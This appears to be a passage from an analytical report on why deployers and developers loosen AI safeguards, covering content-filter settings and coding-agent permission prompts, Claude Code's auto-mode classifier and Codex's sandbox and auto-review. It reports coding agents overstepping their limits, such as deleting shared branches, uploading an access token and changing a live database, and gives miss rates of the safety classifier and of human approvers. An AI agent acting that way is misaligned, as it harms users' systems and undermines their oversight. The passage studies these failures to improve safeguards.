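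Some services make it hard for deployers to choose a good threshold. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tested 19 filters, notes that many commercial ones, including Azure's and Bedrock's, don't reveal the score behind each decision. A deployer who sees only a level or a verdict can't tell whether a slightly looser setting would have prevented a false alarm.

### Replacing the provider's filter with another

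A deployer can also switch off the provider's filter and use another, such as a specialised moderation model or a general-purpose model instructed to moderate. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared these two kinds of model. All four specialised models raised fewer false alarms than the general models, which wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. But the specialised models could miss more when the harm was one their makers hadn't designed them to detect.

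A model can have few false alarms because it flags very little. One of the general models with a low false-alarm rate let through the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". The statement contains no slur or swear word, so a filter that relies on offensive vocabulary has little to detect. A deployer who judges a filter only by customers' complaints would not notice this miss.

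A deployer's instructions can also greatly change how much a general model flags. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human reviewers flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Google's Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% with one kind of example in its instructions and 55.1% with another. At the higher rate, at least 95% of its flags were false alarms. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% throughout, so some models are much better suited to moderation.

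Test results don't transfer reliably from one product to another. *TRACE* found that Google's ShieldGemma filters blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content, but in the earlier test on pregnancy questions, ShieldGemma flagged none of the questions. PolyGuard-8B struck a good balance on users' prompts in *TRACE*, but its F1 score on the models' answers was only 0.30. A deployer testing a filter on its own traffic should therefore look at questions and answers separately.

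### What developers report doing about safety

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build products on models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each, surveyed 86 more and examined 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents.

Of the 18 developers interviewed, 13 worried about harmful, biased or inappropriate output, but only seven described filtering the model's inputs or outputs. One ran Meta's Llama Guard on the model's answers, and another used simple text rules to remove private information. Fourteen tested their models for safety, but some only tried a few questions and read the replies.

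| Practice | Interviewees who described it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Testing the model's safety | 14 |
| Keeping documentation | 10 |
| Collecting users' feedback on safety | 9 |
| Relying on other companies to follow safe practices | 8 |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | 7 |
| Monitoring inputs and outputs | 7 |

The other 11 interviewees may also have had filters. The researchers asked open questions, so someone could have had a provider's filter running and not mentioned it. Defaults are easy to forget, so interviews are a poor way to find out who has kept one.

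The survey didn't ask about filtering. To keep it short, Gao and colleagues included only practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned, and slightly fewer than half had mentioned filtering. The least common practice in the survey was collecting users' feedback on safety, which 12.8% of respondents never did. Deployers who don't collect this feedback have fewer chances to learn what their filters have missed.

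Eight interviewees relied on the companies behind their models to follow safe practices. Such developers are likely to keep the provider's default settings. On Azure, they would have four filters at medium severity, but on a recent Gemini model they would have no adjustable filters switched on, perhaps without realising it.

Lack of staff and money may explain much of the unevenness. In the survey, 83% of respondents agreed that a shortage of people made safety harder to handle, and 74% agreed that a shortage of money and time did. A smaller share, 64%, saw a conflict between safety and performance, while 14% disagreed that there was one. For these developers, a safeguard that takes work to set up may be a bigger problem than one that blocks too much. This supports using protective defaults, which require no work until they cause problems.

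Harmful, biased or inappropriate output appeared in 32.4% of the incidents, but the database can't show whether filters would have helped. The incidents involved other developers' products, including self-driving cars, and people are more likely to report a harmful answer than a filter that worked.

The study has other limits. The researchers contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but interviewed only 13 of them. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. Many Hugging Face users run downloaded models on their own computers, so they may never see a provider's settings page. Most importantly, Gao and colleagues recorded what developers described and didn't look at their settings. The study shows that safety practices vary widely, but not how many deployers keep a filter they received, loosen it, or drop several at once.

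### How to count filter settings

Google's settings usually appear in a product's code, so researchers could count them in public projects, as Oltrogge and colleagues did with Android apps. They would have to know which model each project used, because the default for code that doesn't mention the filters was "Block some" in July 2024 but is "Off" for a recent model. Public code also includes many experiments that no customer uses, so a count of projects could differ greatly from a count of products.

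Because Google changed the default, researchers could compare projects that used a model with the filters on by default with projects that used one with them off. In the first group, they could count how many projects loosened one filter, loosened all of them or left them alone. In the second, they could count how many turned any on. The first group would show whether separate settings lead developers to make narrow changes. Researchers would also have to check for copied code, which was common in Android apps, because some developers copy an example that uses the same setting for every category.

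Azure's settings belong to the customer's account and mostly don't appear in code, so outsiders can't count them this way. Microsoft already shows each company which of that company's filters are disabled, so it could more easily publish how many customers have changed each filter and whether they changed the others on the same day. To tell whether customers changed a filter because it was too strict or because they dislike filters in general, it would also need to report how often each filter was blocking requests before the change.

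### Leaving for another model

A deployer who can't loosen a filter may still be able to use a different model. Switching takes little work for some companies. Donoher's team, for example, ran a system that let several products use models from different providers. A deployer may even be able to avoid a strict safeguard without changing providers. The moderator who answered Mujtaba suggested testing GPT-5.1 or 5.2 because the newer GPT-5.4 models seemed somewhat more restrictive.

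A company that leaves a provider over one filter loses the others too, and the next provider's defaults may be looser. For example, a company that leaves Azure for the Gemini API because of the self-harm filter goes from four filters at medium severity to none, unless it turns Google's filters on. Google's locked protections and the model's own refusals still apply, but the company has lost its hate-speech filter without deciding to remove it.

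This limits what Microsoft can achieve by refusing approval. If each refused customer would have switched off only one of the four filters, refusal keeps that filter on for those who stay, but a customer who leaves for a provider with its filters off loses all four. In that case, if more than a quarter of the refused customers leave in this way and never turn the new filters on, refusal leaves fewer filters on than approval would have. Customers like nonplasmic, who want every filter gone, make refusal compare better, because they would have switched off all four if approved.

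Deployers can also download a model and run it on their own computers. No provider's filter checks the traffic there, so they have to add any filters themselves, as the interviewee with Llama Guard did. They can also choose altered copies shared by other people, which refuse fewer requests than the original models were trained to refuse.

Download counts for these altered models would give only a rough estimate of how many deployers leave because of strict safeguards. One company may download the same model many times, and hobbyists and researchers download models that never reach a customer. Companies also change models for other reasons, such as price or quality, and some of Gao and colleagues' interviewees did so to make their products safer. A provider could get a better estimate by checking how many of the customers who asked it to loosen a filter were still sending requests six months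 later.

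## What did users do when coding agents asked permission for every action?

Neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have published how many customers loosen their content filters. Anthropic has published similar figures for the permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for approval before almost every command or file change. The figures are based on records of what users did rather than users' recollections, but Anthropic published them to argue for replacing most of the prompts.

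### Approve, configure or skip

Permission prompts exist because coding agents sometimes do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, lists several cases from inside the company in which an agent went further than the user had intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database.

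A developer who was tired of approving Claude Code's commands could set up a sandbox, write allow-rules or skip the prompts altogether. A sandbox closes the agent off from the rest of the computer, so its mistakes do less harm. But the developer has to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. An allow-rule lets the agent run a particular kind of command without asking. Skipping the prompts required no setup beyond starting the program with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" flag.

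Like SELinux, Claude Code therefore had separable safeguards and a master switch. A developer could exempt one command and keep the prompts for all the others, or turn off every prompt at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the strict default as "purposefully conservative" and admits that it stopped people from starting a large task and walking away.

Even with the master switch on, Claude Code still obeys any rule that forbids a particular command, and it asks before deleting critical folders unless the user turns off that prompt separately, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A project's own settings file can't turn on the master switch, according to an earlier version of the same guide. Downloading someone else's project therefore doesn't turn it on.

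### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company took this as a sign that many users were approving prompts without reading them. It pointed out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

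The approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because someone who read every command carefully would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless and useful. Doctors at Leuven overrode most of their most serious drug alerts, and pharmacists usually agreed with them. A user may also reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong feature. Still, the 39% suggests that people will think about a request when requests are infrequent and each describes a whole piece of work.

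Some independent evidence comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use coding agents and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |
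| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They refuse to give blanket permission | 22.4% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |

Respondents could choose several answers. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the actual share of careful readers is probably below half. One interviewee said approving requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

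About 62% of respondents also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it act with full control of the machine. Some interviewees gave blanket approval for most actions but kept passwords or certain commands off-limits, which is close to a scoped exception. So at least some people who dislike the prompts still want control over certain actions.

### Allow-rules that cover almost everything

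People often wrote much cruder distinctions into their settings. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions that the operating system carries out. It also found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing all Python commands.

Those two percentages seem to refer to all active command-line users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they refer only to users with rules, about 24% of active users had a very broad rule. Very broad rules were common either way, and the share of users with rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

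A Python program can delete files, change settings or send data over the internet. If a developer allows every Python command to avoid approving a test script, that one exception removes most of the protection, because the agent can then run almost anything it writes into a script without asking.

Broad rules are tempting to Claude Code users because the annoying prompts come from many different commands. Suppose a day's work produces 100 prompts, 40 of them for Python commands that all differ slightly. A rule allowing one exact command removes one prompt, while a rule allowing all Python commands removes 40. Honda owners, by contrast, could stop most of the beeping by turning off one lane warning, so they had little reason to turn off anything else.

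This also helps explain why users started a quarter of interactive sessions with all permission checks bypassed, although they could have exempted commands one at a time. The keep-or-drop model predicts that people will use the master switch when the troublesome safeguard is hard to find. When the trouble comes from dozens of commands, users have to keep looking for the next one to exempt.

That figure is a quarter of sessions, not of users, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. Some of those users may have been working inside an isolated container, where Anthropic recommends skipping the prompts. They would have replaced one protection with another, as some of Microsoft's customers did when they turned off security defaults.

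Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure is even harder to interpret. It counts developers who once silenced a single command together with those who never see a prompt, so we can't tell from it how many people switched everything off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, actions went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little. For instance, a prompt may show a command that runs a script but not what the script will do. The paper concludes that frequent and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. People mostly write reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't show how often automatic approval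 causes trouble.

Asking users to write better rules in advance may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that users wrote themselves with approval of each action and with automated review. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they were still prompted to decide, and they approved most of the actions that went too far.

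### How auto mode works

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. At launch, the agent could read files without review, and it could also make edits inside the project's folder, which developers can check afterwards. The classifier reviewed most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It compared each action with what the user had asked for and with a list of more than twenty rules, such as not irreversibly destroying data.

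If a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" and it prepares to delete branches on a server that colleagues also use, the classifier should block the command, because the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The review has two stages. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision about whether to flag the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. Actions that aren't flagged go ahead. If an action is flagged, the classifier reasons about it at more length and makes a final decision. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions that had gone too far and on 1,000 artificial cases in which an agent sent private data elsewhere.

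| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, real cases | Misses, artificial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on nine misses in only 52 real cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

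A hypothetical example helps show why Anthropic accepted this tradeoff. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the quick check alone would catch about nine of them and block roughly 850 harmless actions. With both stages, the classifier would catch about eight and block 40 harmless ones, so it would miss about one more dangerous action but raise about 810 fewer false alarms.

A false alarm is also less disruptive than it is with a filter that simply blocks. When the classifier rejects an action, Claude Code receives the reason and usually tries something safer, so the user may not have to do anything. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it's running unattended.

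In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks for a tidier set of code changes hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to prevent this, but every fix caused more problems than it solved.

Auto mode's effect on safety depends on how the user handled permission requests before. Anthropic concedes that it's arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request. It's a large improvement for someone who had been skipping all the prompts, because it catches 83% of dangerous actions.

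Auto mode also ignores allow-rules that would let almost any command run, such as the one for all Python commands. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Counting the broad rules in users' settings would therefore exaggerate how much protection those users are missing now.

### What 1,053 testers approved

To compare the classifier with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session the research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

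| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Running both would have stopped 89.6%, only six more commands than auto mode alone.

The testers were also worse at spotting the commands that auto mode missed. They rejected about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. So asking a person to approve every action is a poor backup for the classifier, at least under these conditions. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful cases, but the study didn't test that.

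Testers became less vigilant as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. The compliance budget would predict this decline, but it explains only part of the failure, because even near the start, five out of six testers approved a command that could have done serious damage. Some may already have had a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work. Part of the decline might also have occurred because testers who approved commands quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

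The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects and the dangerous command didn't run even if they approved it. People whose own files are at risk would probably catch more. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Researchers could find out how much the stakes matter by paying testers for each dangerous command they reject and deducting money for each harmless one they reject.

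The study also doesn't report how often the classifier raised false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, but Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

If real developers are anywhere near as inattentive as the testers, they have good reason to resent the prompts. Suppose Claude Code asks for permission 100 times a day, each prompt takes five seconds, and one in 5,000 is dangerous. Over 220 working days, a developer would spend about 31 hours on prompts and see four or five dangerous commands. At the testers' average rate, the developer would stop 0.6 of them, or one for about every 51 hours spent on prompts. By Herley's reasoning about security advice, the prompts would be worthwhile only if a dangerous command did more than 51 hours' worth of damage. Reading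 the prompts more carefully would stop more of these commands but take longer.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

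This comparison has real stakes, which the testers' study lacked, but it depends on which sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm. If the monitoring flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

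Users had also chosen auto mode themselves at that point, so they may have been doing different work or had more experience. The same goes for Anthropic's claim that companies' auto-mode users complete about 25% more code changes than others. Anthropic could have dealt with both problems when it changed the default in August by first giving auto mode to a random half of new users and comparing the two groups.

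The comparison doesn't include sessions with all the checks bypassed. Auto mode may make the most difference in those sessions, since nothing else checks what the agent does to the user's files.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode went from an experiment to the default for most users in about six months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Team customers can turn on auto mode as a research preview |
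| 14 August | New sessions start in auto mode on individual and Team plans |
| 25 September | So do interactive sessions through other companies' cloud services |
| 28 September | So do interactive sessions on every remaining plan, including Enterprise |
| Late October | Planned start of auto mode as the default in most other Claude apps on individual and Team plans |

Hall (2026) reported the August change in *PSA* on the day it took effect. The September dates come from Anthropic's list of changes to Claude Code. According to that list, auto mode applies only if nobody has configured another mode.

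Users who had already chosen a mode kept it. On individual and Team plans, those with a different default in their personal settings might see one message asking whether they wanted to switch. This goes further than Fedora's mailing-list appeal to people who had disabled SELinux. But the new default doesn't apply when a developer starts Claude Code with the flag that skips permissions, so the change may have the least effect on the people with the least protection.

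When Anthropic's Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, it can now also offer to approve the command and switch to auto mode. This gives users who are fed up with prompts a safer alternative when they might otherwise look up how to turn off all permission checks. PyTorch's error message works similarly.

Price may also have mattered. The classifier uses a small amount of extra computing for each action it reviews. Individual and Team users paid for that computing until August, whereas skipping the prompts cost nothing extra. Anthropic stopped charging those users in August and most other customers in September.

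The 25% figure for sessions that start with every check bypassed dates from before the change, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a newer one, which would help show whether the change worked. The best evidence it offers is an account from one customer, Gusto, which adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. The classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. That fits the idea that people who skip prompts will accept a less annoying safeguard, but Anthropic picked the example.

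### Prompts and sandboxes in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes with a sandbox switched on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that by default the agent has no network access and can usually affect only the current project. A separate setting determines when it has to ask the user. Codex can therefore do routine work without prompts and ask only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox.

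According to OpenAI's documentation, developers using Codex can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. Codex also has a single flag that removes both protections. In Claude Code, someone who skips the prompts has a sandbox only if they set one up themselves.

Having separate settings didn't prevent the problem that Claude Code had. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (April 2026) that until then users could either approve actions frequently or use Full Access, which removes the friction along with the oversight. The separate settings may have made little difference to people who just picked one of the available modes.

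The team's solution was Auto-review, in which a second agent decides on requests to go beyond the sandbox. Sessions stop for a person's approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, compared with the 97% that Claude Code's users approved, so a high approval rate evidently doesn't have to mean that nobody is checking. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI lists the user as the default reviewer in its documentation, so developers have to turn on Auto-review.

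OpenAI has also been separating settings that it used to bundle. It removed Codex's "full-auto" flag, which had set the sandbox and the approvals together, so developers who used it now have to specify each one (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Earlier in the year, it had split Codex's approval setting into five categories that developers can switch individually (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*).

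If a developer switches off the prompts in one of these categories, Codex rejects the requests instead of allowing them. Claude Code has a mode that works the same way, which Anthropic recommends for automated scripts. Both stop the prompts without removing the protection, but they are little use to someone who needs the agent to carry out the rejected actions.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the share of Codex sessions that use Full Access. It would be useful to compare that share with Claude Code's 25%, since both products serve similar developers but only Codex starts with a sandbox. If far fewer Codex users removed all the protection, it would suggest that people give up less protection when the default interrupts them less.

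### Individual developers and their employers

Most of this evidence concerns one person deciding how to handle prompts on one computer. Anthropic's usage figures don't separate hobbyists from employees whose companies manage their settings. But context seems to matter, since 31% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

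A company can also make some of these choices for its developers. Administrators can set the mode Claude Code sessions start in, or lock auto mode off if they want people to review actions themselves. For the desktop app, company policy controls whether employees on Team and Enterprise plans can use the bypass mode. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, partly so that nobody had to maintain lists of allowed commands by hand.

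OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives similar settings that the company uses for its own staff. They require employees to keep Codex inside the sandbox, which rarely interrupts anyone, and send the more disruptive approval requests to the reviewing agent. An ordinary company may not have the staff to work out these settings, but it can copy them.

Permission prompts interrupt people even when nothing is wrong, so Claude Code's users probably had more reason to switch off their safeguard than a deployer has to switch off a filter with few false alarms. But many skipped the prompts even though, unlike most deployers of content filters, they were risking their own files and their employers' systems.

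Content filters could use one part of auto mode. If a model received the reason for a block, as Claude Code does, it could rewrite a blocked answer to the gynaecologist in more clinical language. A false alarm would then delay the answer by a few seconds instead of withholding it. The provider would have to check that harmful answers didn't get through in politer words.
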